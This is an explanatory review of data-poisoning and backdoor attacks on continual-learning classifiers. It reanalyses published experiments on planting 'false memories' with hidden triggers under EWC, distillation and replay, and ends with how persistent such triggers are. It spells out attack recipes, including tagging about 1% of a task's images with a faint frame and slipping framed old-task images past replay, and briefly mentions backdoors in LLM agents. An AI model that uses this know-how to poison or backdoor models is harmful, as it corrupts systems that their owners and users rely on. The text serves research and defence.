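# False memories in continual learning: how stored knowledge can be implanted, erased and defended

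## How continual learning protects old knowledge, and what an attacker can reach

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. A typical example is a home robot that knows a set of objects when it is delivered and has to learn new ones afterward. Companies often avoid the problem by retraining the whole model from scratch on all their data, which takes a great deal of computing. They can't do this when the old data are private, lost or too bulky to keep.

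The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on new ones. Researchers have built many mechanisms to prevent it. More recently, some have asked whether a person who tampers with part of the training can use a continual learner against its owner. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) borrowed the term "false memory" from psychology, where it means a recollection distorted by misleading information after the event. In a continual learner, a false memory is a wrong association about an earlier task, planted by an attacker and triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. An attacker may also want the model to forget the earlier task altogether.

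### Why networks forget

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on one task sets the weights to values that give low error on that task. Training on a second task then changes the same weights to lower the second task's error, and nothing in ordinary training keeps them near their old values. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic forgetting after even a little new training (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Some researchers in the 1980s had expected milder damage, because many small weight changes might cancel out in their effect on the old task. The same network learns both tasks if their examples are mixed together during training, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

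A common test bed is split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the split version cuts it into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. How hard this is depends on what the model has to work out at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, distinguished three settings:

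- In task-incremental learning the model receives the image and the number of the task. If it is the first task, the model only has to choose between 0 and 1.
- In domain-incremental learning the task number is missing, but every task has the same two possible answers. The model has to say whether the digit is the first or the second of its pair, which here amounts to even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning the model has to name the digit, out of all ten. It must therefore tell a 1 from a 2, although the two never appeared in the same task.

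In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran the main protection methods in all three settings. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the five tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Distillation (Learning without Forgetting) | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
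| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Stored replay, 100 images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Separate network per task | 99.6 | – | – |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A network that recognises only the final pair of digits scores about 20% in the last column. So the weight penalty, which looks nearly perfect in the first column, prevents almost no forgetting in the last. Any attack on it in the class-incremental setting starts from a model that has already forgotten most of what it learned.

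### Weight penalties

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the model trains on a new task, EWC minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of the previous task, $I_i$ is its estimated importance for earlier tasks and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. (The original has $\lambda/2$, which only rescales $\lambda$.) Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, stiffer for the weights that matter more. The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that solve a task equally well, so that a solution to the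 new task probably lies close to the old one. Equal stiffness for all weights does not work. In their experiments it reduced forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the second task.

The importance $I_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

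To estimate it, one runs the old task's images $x$ through the trained network and measures how steeply the log-probability of each answer $y$ changes when weight $i$ moves slightly. The estimate is the square of that slope, averaged over the answers (weighted by the probability the network gives them) and over the images. A weight that hardly affects the outputs gets a value near zero and stays free to change.

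Researchers compute the Fisher information in several ways. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, again split into five two-class tasks, the exact calculation gave 84.9% accuracy, a cruder version common in software libraries gave 83.4%, and training without EWC gave 69.5%. On split MNIST, the cruder version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one to perform best. The same $\lambda$ in two papers can therefore give very different amounts of protection, which makes attacks harder to compare across papers.

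A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but found that it makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (learning new things).

### Distillation from earlier outputs

A second family leaves the weights free and constrains what the network outputs. The best-known example is Learning without Forgetting, from Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*. Before training on a new task, the method runs the new task's images through the old network and records the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. It then adds output units for the new classes, trains those alone for a while, and finally trains all the weights together on

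$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y_i' \log \hat{y}_i'$$

where $y'$ stands for the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}'$ for the current ones. The prime marks a softening step: the method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales so that they sum to one. Li and Hoiem used $\tau = 2$, which gives more weight to the small probabilities, where the old network's sense of which classes resemble each other is found.

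On split MNIST, distillation preserves what the network learned about 0s and 1s by training it to reproduce its old responses to images of 2s and 3s. This works when the tasks look alike. Van de Ven and Tolias also tested permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way. In the task-incremental setting, distillation did worse there than no protection at all (69.8% accuracy against 81.8%). The method preserves old behaviour only on the new task's images, so an attacker who supplies those images also chooses the inputs on which the protection acts.

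### Replay

Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training data of the new one. They may be real examples from a small store, often called a buffer, or imitations from a generative model that learns alongside the main one. A common loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N} L_{\text{current}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) L_{\text{replay}}$$

with $N$ the number of tasks so far. By the fifth task, four fifths of the weight lies on replayed material.

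Replay is the only family in the table that does well in every setting. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest this is because a network has to be trained on two classes together at some point to tell them apart, such as a 1 from a 2, and penalties on weights or outputs don't provide that training. How well generative replay works depends on how good its imitations are. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, it reached 9.7% accuracy in the class-incremental setting, compared with 7.7% for no protection and 37.6% for replay with stored images. Storing images takes space and may raise privacy problems.

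Generative replay also needs labels for the examples it generates, and in the standard version a saved copy of the main model supplies them. If that copy mislabels an example, the next round of training uses the wrong label.

### Separate parameters or prompts

The last family gives each task its own parameters. In the extreme case, each task has its own network, and no forgetting can occur. Other versions switch on a different subset of units for each task. These methods only work if the task is given with each input, so they have no score in two of the table's columns. With large pretrained models, a popular variant freezes the network and trains a prompt, a short set of input vectors, for each task. Some prompt methods choose the prompt by comparing the input with stored keys, which removes the need for a task number but means the method can pick the wrong prompt.

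In all these methods, "memory" means trained weights and replayed data. It excludes the notes, documents and chat history that an AI agent looks up while it works; tampering with those is a different problem and doesn't change the weights. Weight-penalty methods keep their memory entirely in the weights and saved importance values, while stored replay keeps part of it in a file of examples that someone could edit.

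### Kinds of attack

Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual division into indiscriminate attacks, which lower overall accuracy; targeted attacks, which aim at particular inputs; and backdoors.

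A backdoor is a planted association between a trigger and an output. The attacker takes a small share of the training images, adds the trigger (a grey square in one corner, say), gives them a false label and puts them back into the training set. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but gives the false label when the trigger is present. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the test-time input, so that a model trained on clean data misclassifies it. A backdoor attack also alters the test-time input, but it exploits a weakness the attacker planted during training.

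A backdoor aimed at an earlier task produces a false memory. Umer and colleagues also describe the result as forgetting, which can mislead because their poisoned models still classified clean images of that task correctly. An erasure attack does cause forgetting, and the model fails on ordinary images of the earlier task without a trigger. Kluss (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, describes a third kind of attack that uses "learning blockers", poisoned data that make the current task or later ones harder to learn. Kluss found them effective against three replay-based methods in more than 4,480 simulations. Because the damage may affect a task whose data have not yet arrived, checking the model right after the poisoned step can miss it.

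### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Two attacks with the same effect can require very different knowledge and access. The weakest attacker in this literature supplies the data for one task. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) assumes that the attacker poisons a small part of the current task's data and that the learner has no access to earlier data. Pawlak and colleagues let the attacker corrupt every image in a task. That would be an odd assumption in ordinary training, where one supplier rarely provides most of the data, but in continual learning a single supplier's batch may be a whole task. The defender usually takes the validation set from the same batch, so the attacker can corrupt that too.

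The percentage of poisoned data depends on whether it is measured against one task or all tasks. A split MNIST task has about 12,000 training images, so poisoning 1% of one task takes about 120 images, or 0.2% of the full training set.

An attacker with access to several tasks can spread the poison across them or repeat it. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attacks on overall accuracy by how many tasks they hit, whether the size of each change has a limit, and whether the poison shifts the distribution of the data. Access to the stored examples gives an attacker a separate way to do harm. A buffer of 100 images per class is tiny, and the learner trains on it again in every later task, so one bad entry can do harm many times.

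Some attackers can also reach the model itself. An attacker who can read the weights can calculate poison that fits them. Of the six earlier attacks in Pawlak and colleagues' comparison, four needed to read the weights and four needed data from several tasks. (They put Umer and colleagues' work in the second group, although one of its experiments poisoned only the last task.) An attacker who can rewrite the weights or the training code has little need for poison, because they can change $\lambda$, the labels or the weights directly. That much access would compromise any model, so an attack that succeeds with it is weak evidence about continual learning in particular.

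### Measuring the damage

The standard measure of forgetting is backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the model has learned the later ones. With $T$ tasks, and $R_{t,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

If a model scores 99% on each of four tasks just after learning them and 80% on each after learning the fifth, backward transfer is −19 points. An erasure attack lowers this figure. A good backdoor leaves it almost unchanged, because the test images don't contain the trigger. A learning blocker can even raise it, because accuracy on a poorly learned task has less room to fall. Detecting a learning blocker therefore requires checking $R_{i,i}$, the accuracy on task $i$ just after the model learns it.

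For backdoors the measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

A count of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label should leave out those whose true label is already the attacker's. It should also be compared with the rate at which an unpoisoned model gives that label to the same inputs. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) reported rates of 98% and 100% for two replay methods on photographs of house numbers. Without an attack, those models were only 63% and 55% accurate on the targeted task. Because there were only two possible labels, any error on an image from the other class would give it the attacker's label, so some of the 98% and 100% would probably have occurred anyway.

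### Three claims

Papers on this subject often run together three claims that need different evidence. One is that an attacker can poison a continual learner. A single successful attack, set against a clean run, is enough to show it. Another is that forgetting-prevention fails to stop the attack, which takes a successful attack on a model with the protection switched on. The boldest is that forgetting-prevention makes the attack worse. To test that one, an experimenter has to run the same attack with the protection on and off, or at several strengths, and compare the damage

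$$D(\lambda) = A_{\text{clean}}(\lambda) - A_{\text{poisoned}}(\lambda)$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the tasks in question. The claim holds if $D$ grows with $\lambda$. For a backdoor, the attack success rate takes the place of $D$.

Umer and colleagues argued for the boldest claim, reasoning that an algorithm that preserves what the model has learned will also preserve misinformation. This is plausible, because nothing in the EWC penalty separates a true association from a planted one. But all their attack experiments used EWC, so the results support only the first two claims. The effect may also be small. The importance $I_i$ is an average over training images, so if 1% of them carry the trigger, they contribute 1% of the terms. Unless the slopes on those images are unusually steep, the weights that carry the backdoor may get little extra protection.

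Pawlak and colleagues varied the protection strength, $\lambda$, for an attack that corrupts the images of one task and leaves their labels correct. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased the attack's accuracy drop on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points and reduced the drop on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4. The larger drop on earlier tasks may reflect a higher starting accuracy, because stronger protection also raises accuracy on those tasks when there is no attack. A convincing test would report the clean accuracy at each strength next to the drop.

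Their other comparisons change more than just the protection. When the network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, corrupting one pair of classes left accuracy on the other classes within about a point of the clean run. When it learned the pairs in sequence with Learning without Forgetting, one version of the attack lowered accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. This difference shows the danger of learning in sequence, but the network that trained on everything at once also had clean examples of the other classes throughout. Replay gives a continual learner some of the same benefit. With a buffer of 2,000 examples and plain training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the unpoisoned tasks again stayed within a point of the clean run. Every example from earlier tasks in that buffer was guaranteed to be clean, which Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic.

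## False memories planted with a hidden trigger

Research on false memories in continual learners began with three papers from Rowan University between 2020 and 2022, the first by Umer and colleagues. They drew on a finding in psychology called the misinformation effect, which is that eyewitnesses often mistake a later, wrong account of an event for what they saw.

*Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical experiment. Participants looked at pictures of eight events, such as the theft of a phone. Three hours later they read accounts of the same events, and one group's accounts contained false details. For example, a man who took a blue candy box in the pictures took a red one in the text. The next day everyone chose among three versions of each detail. The misled group picked the false version from the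 text 41% of the time, and a wrong version found in neither the pictures nor the text only 9% of the time. In *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found the effect when people described the events in their own words. People mentioned the false details less often than other wrong details before reading the false accounts, but more often afterwards.

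The attack on a continual learner follows the same order. Task 1 is the original event, a poisoned later task supplies the misinformation, and a final test on Task 1 serves as the memory test. In both cases, nobody tampers with the original experience. But a misled witness gives the wrong answer to an ordinary question about the event, while the network errs only when the image contains the trigger. The misinformation given to a witness is also about the event itself, whereas the poisoned images in the basic attack come from a different task and contain nothing about Task 1. Umer and colleagues caution that it may be unreasonable to ascribe psychological properties to networks.

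### How the attack works

The attacker in the 2020 paper can add training data and alter images at test time, but can't see or change the weights. The attack has four steps:

1. The learner trains on Task 1 with clean data.
2. When a later task arrives, the attacker takes a random 1% of its training images, draws a small grey square (3 × 3 pixels) in the lower right corner of each, gives them a false label and adds them to the training set.
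3. The learner trains on the clean and tagged images together, with EWC switched on.
4. After the last task, the attacker draws the same square on images from Task 1 and gives them to the model.

In the third step the learner minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta;\; X \cup X_b,\; y \cup y_b) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the clean images and labels of the current task, and $X_b$ and $y_b$ are the tagged images and their false labels. The attacker changes only the first term. The old weights $\theta_i^*$ and importance values $I_i$ in the penalty come from earlier tasks. If those tasks were clean, the penalty contains no trace of the backdoor. It simply discourages changes to important weights, including any changes that would install the backdoor. It can begin to preserve the planted association only when another task follows, because $\theta_i^*$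 and $I_i$ then reflect the poisoned training. Umer and colleagues' argument that EWC preserves misinformation can therefore apply only to a backdoor that has at least one more task to survive.

The attack has three versions, each tested on sequences of five tasks. The sustained version poisons every task after the first, the short-term version poisons the last two, and the acute version poisons only the last. On permuted MNIST, where every task uses all 60,000 training images, these versions add 2,400, 1,200 and 600 tagged images. The attacker takes them from the digits 1 to 9 and labels them all 0. On split MNIST, the versions use about 480, 240 and 120 tagged images, and the attacker labels the second digit of each pair as the first, so a tagged 3 is labeled 2.

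### How many tagged images the model got wrong

Umer and colleagues did not report accuracy on tagged images alone. They tagged 10%, 25% or 50% of Task 1's test images and reported accuracy on the whole mixture. If $f$ is the tagged share, $A_0$ the accuracy on untagged images and $A_{\text{tag}}$ the accuracy on tagged ones, then

$$A(f) = (1-f)\,A_0 + f\,A_{\text{tag}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_{\text{tag}} = \frac{A(f) - (1-f)\,A_0}{f}$$

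For the sustained attack on permuted MNIST, with half the images tagged, this gives (0.6864 − 0.5 × 0.9797) / 0.5 = 0.393. The results with 10% and 25% of the images tagged give nearly the same value. The table shows the calculation for all six experiments, with half of the test images tagged (accuracy on Task 1, in %).

| Benchmark | Attack | Untagged images | Half tagged | Tagged images (calculated) |
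|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Sustained | 98.0 | 68.6 | 39 |
| Permuted MNIST | Short-term | 98.0 | 90.4 | 83 |
| Permuted MNIST | Acute | 98.1 | 91.4 | 85 |
| Split MNIST | Sustained | 98.6 | 76.1 | 54 |
| Split MNIST | Short-term | 98.3 | 76.0 | 54 |
| Split MNIST | Acute | 96.4 | 75.1 | 54 |

Umer and colleagues' claim that the attacker gains "complete control" of the model does not fit the results on permuted MNIST. The model still classified about 85% of the tagged images correctly after the acute attack, and 39% even after the sustained attack. They based the claim partly on accuracy falling in proportion to the share of tagged test images. But the equation above gives a straight line for any trigger that lowers accuracy, however weak.

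The calculation depends a little on which digits carried the tag at test time. In training, the attacker on permuted MNIST tagged only the digits 1 to 9, but Umer and colleagues don't say whether the test tags also skipped the 0s. If 0s were tagged too, they made up about a tenth of the tagged test images, and the attacker's label was correct for them. Excluding them lowers 39% to about 33% and 85% to about 83%.

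On split MNIST the same uncertainty matters more, because Task 1 has only two possible answers. If both digits were tagged, 54% is close to chance, but if only 1s were tagged, the attack failed on just over half of them. Umer and colleagues expected tagged Task 1 images to receive one of the four false labels planted in the later tasks (2, 4, 6 or 8). This could hardly happen in their setup, which was task-incremental and used the EWC code of van de Ven and Tolias. In that setting, the code gives each task its own output units and activates only those of the task being tested, so the answer for a Task 1 image is always 0 or 1. Training never connects the tag with either answer, so the tag can affect Task 1 only through the hidden layers, which all the tasks share.

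The tag may even have pushed answers away from the attacker's label, which was the first digit of the pair and so would be 0 for Task 1. Of Task 1's test images, 54% are 1s, so a model that answered "1" to every tagged image would get the accuracy shown in the table. Umer and colleagues gave no attack success rate, so their figures don't show whether the tag controlled the answers or only confused the model.

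They noticed that the acute attack on split MNIST left slightly lower accuracy than the sustained one (75.1% against 76.1%), although it used a quarter of the poison. They thought the difference was meaningful and suggested that the tag forms a stronger association with one false label than with four. The calculation suggests instead that the whole gap came from untagged images, on which the acute model was about two points worse. Accuracy on tagged images was the same in both cases. They reported no spread over repeated runs, so the two-point difference may be due to chance.

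Separate output units may also explain why the acute attack did so little on permuted MNIST, where each task has its own unit for "0". The pixel scrambling is another possible cause. Umer and colleagues don't say whether they drew the square before or after scrambling. If they drew it before, the scrambling moved its nine pixels to different positions in each task, and a model poisoned only in Task 5 was never trained on the Task 1 version of the square.

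Doubling the number of poisoned images from 600 to 1,200 barely helped the attacker, but using 2,400 over four tasks helped a great deal. Perhaps seeing the tag in several tasks teaches the model to respond to it whatever else is in the image, or perhaps the larger number of images is enough. Putting all 2,400 tagged images in the last task would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### A fainter trigger that works better

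Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, replaced the grey square with a faint frame around the digit. The frame raises black pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than 8 of 255 grey levels, too faint for people to see. Their 2022 paper gives the frame's width as five pixels. On a 28 × 28 image, a frame that wide covers 460 pixels and adds a total brightness of 13.8, while nine fully white pixels would add only 9. For a network that sums over all the pixels, the invisible frame can be a stronger signal than the visible square.

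They also tested attacks in settings where the model gets no task number at test time. In the domain-incremental setting, all tasks share the same output units, so the digit 0 has the same unit in every task. Their main benchmark was rotated MNIST, in which Task 1 has upright digits and each later task rotates all digits by a fixed random angle of up to 60 degrees. They attacked five methods: EWC, its variant online EWC, synaptic intelligence (another weight penalty that estimates importance differently), and generative replay with and without distillation.

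In 2021 they poisoned all four later tasks, and in 2022 only the last one. Both times the poison was 1% of a task's data. Unlike in 2021, they stated in 2022 which test images carried the frame, namely every Task 1 image except the 0s. A perfect backdoor would therefore leave about 10% accuracy, from the 0s alone. The table shows the 2022 results for Task 1 in the domain-incremental setting (accuracy in %, averaged over ten runs under attack).

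| Benchmark | Method | No attack | Last task poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | EWC | 88 | 10 |
| Rotated MNIST | Online EWC | 87 | 11 |
| Rotated MNIST | Synaptic intelligence | 88 | 14 |
| Rotated MNIST | Generative replay | 95 | 11 |
| Rotated MNIST | Generative replay with distillation | 97 | 11 |
| Split MNIST | Generative replay | 96 | 46 |
| Split MNIST | Generative replay with distillation | 98 | 45 |
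| House numbers (SVHN) | Generative replay | 63 | 14 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Generative replay with distillation | 55 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative replay | 81 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative replay with distillation | 80 | 34 |

On rotated MNIST, "complete control" is a fair description, because the model misclassified nearly every tagged image. Poisoning four tasks instead of one made little difference. EWC's accuracy fell to 9.7% in the 2021 experiment and to 10% in the 2022 one.

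On split MNIST, the model's accuracy was 45% and the untagged 0s make up 46% of the test images, so the model must have classified nearly all of the 0s correctly and nearly all of the tagged 1s incorrectly. Umer and Polikar liken this result to random guessing, but the attack was more effective than that, since a model that guessed would also get half of the 0s wrong. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rates were 99% and 100%, against models that had learned Task 1 much better than the house-number models had.

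Replay did no better in the class-incremental setting. Accuracy on Task 1 of rotated MNIST fell from 73% to 8% for plain generative replay and from 80% to 10% for replay with distillation. The corresponding drops on split MNIST were from 84% to 43% and from 95% to 44%. Umer and Polikar did not test the weight penalties, which fail in this setting even without an attack.

### Why related tasks help the attacker

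The attacker tags only images from the task being poisoned when attacking the weight-penalty methods. This works well on rotated MNIST because the tasks are so similar. A tilted 7 and an upright 7 share most of their features, and both tasks use the same frame and the same output unit for the false label. A model that learns to output "0" when it sees the frame in Task 5 needs no further training to do the same in Task 1. If the tasks were unrelated, it might instead learn that the frame matters only in images that look like Task 5.

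EWC also works best when tasks are related, so Umer and Polikar tested it on rotated MNIST digits rather than split MNIST. This choice favours the attacker. The attack may be harder when a continual learner's tasks introduce new kinds of object instead of new views of the old ones.

Generative replay gives the attacker another problem, because the learner keeps training on correctly labelled imitations of Task 1. A model can fit all its training data by following the frame on images from the current task and ignoring it on images that look like Task 1. Umer and Polikar call this a "built-in, natural defense" against an attacker who doesn't know the learner uses replay.

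An attacker who does know can get around it by taking real images from Task 1, adding the frame and the false label, and slipping them into the data of a later task. The model then trains on Task 1 images with true labels and no frame, and on others with the frame and a false label. Only the frame separates the two groups, so the model learns to associate it with the false label. Replay does little to correct this, because the replayed images were clean and their true labels don't conflict with the false label on framed images. The framed images were about 1% of the fifth task's data, which carry a fifth of the weight in the loss, so about 0.2% of the total weight was enough for the attack to work.

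Umer and Polikar did not test the simpler attack on replay, so they did not measure how well the built-in defence works. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*. They attacked eleven continual-learning methods by poisoning 5% of the data, tagging only images from the current task with a checkerboard trigger. On a sequence of ten permuted-MNIST tasks, poisoning the last task lowered generative replay's accuracy on tagged images from earlier tasks by only about 30%. When they poisoned the first task instead, accuracy on tagged images from the later tasks fell almost to zero.

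Zhong and colleagues suggest that knowledge of earlier tasks, preserved by the protection against forgetting, competes with the planted association. A backdoor in the first task meets no such competition, because the model learns the trigger before it learns the later tasks. If they are right, preventing forgetting makes it harder to plant a backdoor in a later task. Their results don't isolate the value of replay, though, because permuted tasks have less in common than rotated ones, which would also weaken the effect on earlier tasks.

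The attacker needs old images from Task 1, which the learner itself may no longer have. Such images are easy to get from public collections of digits, but much harder to get if they are, for example, a hospital's private scans. Using old images also makes the poison easier to spot. The last task of split MNIST consists of 8s and 9s, so anyone who looked through the images would notice a hundred or so 1s among them, even though the frame is invisible. When the attacker uses images from the current task, the false labels can still be seen, such as a 0 on an image of a 7. The faintness of the frame therefore hides the attack mainly at test time. Umer (2023), in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, later based a defence on that faintness by training the model to respond to a stronger, visible pattern that overpowers the attacker's.

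To use the trigger, an attacker also needs access to the images the model receives. Umer and Polikar suggest that an attacker could make a self-driving car classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A sticker on the sign could serve as a trigger like the grey square, but the faint frame runs around the edge of the picture, so the attacker would have to alter the camera's output to add it.

### What happens to the true memory

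The 2020 results show that the attacked model had not forgotten Task 1, although all three papers describe the effect as forgetting. Without an attack, accuracy on untagged Task 1 images was 97.8% on permuted MNIST and 98.1% on split MNIST, and each attack changed it by less than two points. The trigger overrides the true association only while it is in the image.

The 2021 and 2022 papers give no direct evidence on this point. Umer and Polikar added the frame to every Task 1 test image outside the attacker's class, and didn't report how the poisoned model classified the same images without it. Ordinary accuracy on the other tasks fell by at most five points, so accuracy on Task 1 images without the frame probably didn't fall much more.

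Psychologists have long argued over a similar question, whether misinformation overwrites the original memory or both memories survive and compete when the person tries to recall the event. In a 2023 brain-scanning experiment, Shao and colleagues found that when people gave a false answer, activity in the hippocampus still carried traces of both the original detail and the false one, which favours the competition theory. The attacked networks also fit that theory better, at least in their behaviour.

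The three papers also make claims about retention that their experiments could not test. Umer and colleagues write that the model will not forget the misinformation over time, but every version of the attack poisoned the last task, so the final test came straight after the model had trained on tagged images. Testing retention requires at least one clean task after the last poisoned one. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found that three standard backdoors planted in Task 1 stopped working after two or three more tasks, even with Learning without Forgetting in use.

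The Rowan researchers also did not run an attack with forgetting-prevention switched off in any of the three papers. They could have, because unprotected networks retain plenty of true knowledge for a trigger to override in the task-incremental setting. Van de Ven and Tolias found that such networks still averaged more than 80% accuracy there on both split and permuted MNIST.

Comparing the five protected methods on rotated MNIST doesn't settle the question. Accuracy dropped nearly to the 10% floor for all of them, leaving almost no room for differences, and the replay methods received a different kind of poison. A better experiment would use fewer tagged images, so that the attack succeeded only part of the time, and vary the penalty strength $\lambda$. If only the last task is poisoned, all the knowledge the penalty protects is clean, so a higher $\lambda$ should make the false memory harder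 to plant. Preventing forgetting could help the attacker only afterwards, by preserving the planted association while the model learns further clean tasks.

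## Whether a planted association survives later tasks

Umer and colleagues expected a continual learner to retain planted misinformation, but Guo and colleagues found that three standard backdoors planted in Task 1 weakened over four later clean tasks.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Umer and colleagues based their argument on the EWC penalty, but Guo and colleagues used Learning without Forgetting, which preserves only the network's old responses to the new task's images. None of those images contains the trigger, so the method does nothing to preserve the trigger's effect. Generative replay is a fairer test of the prediction, and the backdoors weakened under it too. Guo and colleagues did not test the three standard backdoors with EWC.

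### How far ordinary backdoors fade

The experiment used ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and the split CIFAR-10 benchmark. It tested three attacks. BadNets stamps the same patch on every poisoned image, while a "dynamic" attack varies the patch from image to image. Narcissus adds a faint pattern to the images but leaves their labels correct, which makes it a clean-label attack.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the failure with heat maps showing which part of a dog photograph drives the model's output. At first the model relies on the trigger in the corner and labels the photograph "cat", but a few tasks later it relies on the dog's face and labels it "dog". With generative replay, the switch came at Task 2 for Narcissus, Task 3 for BadNets and Task 4 for the dynamic attack.

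One photograph is weak evidence, and the average success rates could reflect either a moderate decline or an almost complete loss of the association. With Learning without Forgetting, the three attacks averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks. Even if BadNets, at 75%, worked perfectly for the first two tasks, it must have averaged about 58% over the last three. But each task has only two classes, so a model that guessed at random whenever the patch appeared would give the attacker's label half the time.

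Ordinary triggers can also last. Zhong and colleagues planted a checkerboard trigger in the first of ten permuted-MNIST tasks, and it survived the later tasks. Those tasks all share the same ten labels, whereas each task in split CIFAR-10 adds new classes, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why a trigger fades or lasts

An invented example with a single weight shows what decides the outcome. Suppose that after the poisoned task the weight $\theta$ equals 1, and that the trigger works at 1 and has no effect at 0. A new, clean task pulls the weight towards 0 with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. With EWC switched on, the learner minimises

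$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + \lambda F(\theta - 1)^2$$

where $F$ is the weight's importance (its Fisher information, written $I_i$ earlier). Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta + 2\lambda F(\theta - 1) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{2\lambda F}{1 + 2\lambda F}$$

With the penalty strength fixed at $\lambda = 100$, the weight settles at 0.67 if $F = 0.01$, and most of the trigger's effect survives the new task. If $F = 0.0001$, the weight settles at 0.02 and almost none of the effect survives.

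An ordinary weight could realistically be a hundred times as important as a trigger weight, because $F$ averages over all the training images and perhaps only 1% of them contain the trigger. EWC therefore tends to protect a trigger much less than ordinary knowledge. Raising $\lambda$ to 10,000 would hold the trigger weight at 0.67 but also the ordinary weight at 0.995, leaving the network little freedom to learn anything new.

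The losses also compound, because the penalty in the form of EWC given earlier anchors each weight to its value at the end of the previous task. If every later task pulls the weight in the same direction and $F$ stays at 0.01, the weight falls to 0.67 after one clean task, 0.44 after two and 0.30 after three.

The trigger can also survive if the new task never uses the weight. The new task's loss then doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training leaves the weight at 1 even without a penalty. This happens, for instance, to first-layer weights on a corner pixel that is black in every clean image, because an input of zero produces no gradient. So a backdoor that outlasts several tasks is not in itself evidence that forgetting-prevention preserved it, since the later tasks may not have changed its weights.

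Real triggers act through many weights in several layers, and later tasks will use only some of those weights. In language-model agents, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that a backdoor's survival depended on its initial strength and on whether clean updates changed the weights in the same direction as the backdoor or against it.

### Which weights move

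Guo and colleagues measured how much weights change from task to task. They first trained a small network with three hidden layers on split MNIST, using six methods, and combined the changes into one figure per method. The figure was 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM, a replay method that stores old examples and corrects any training step that would raise the loss on them. Weights generally changed less under methods that constrain weights or outputs than under replay.

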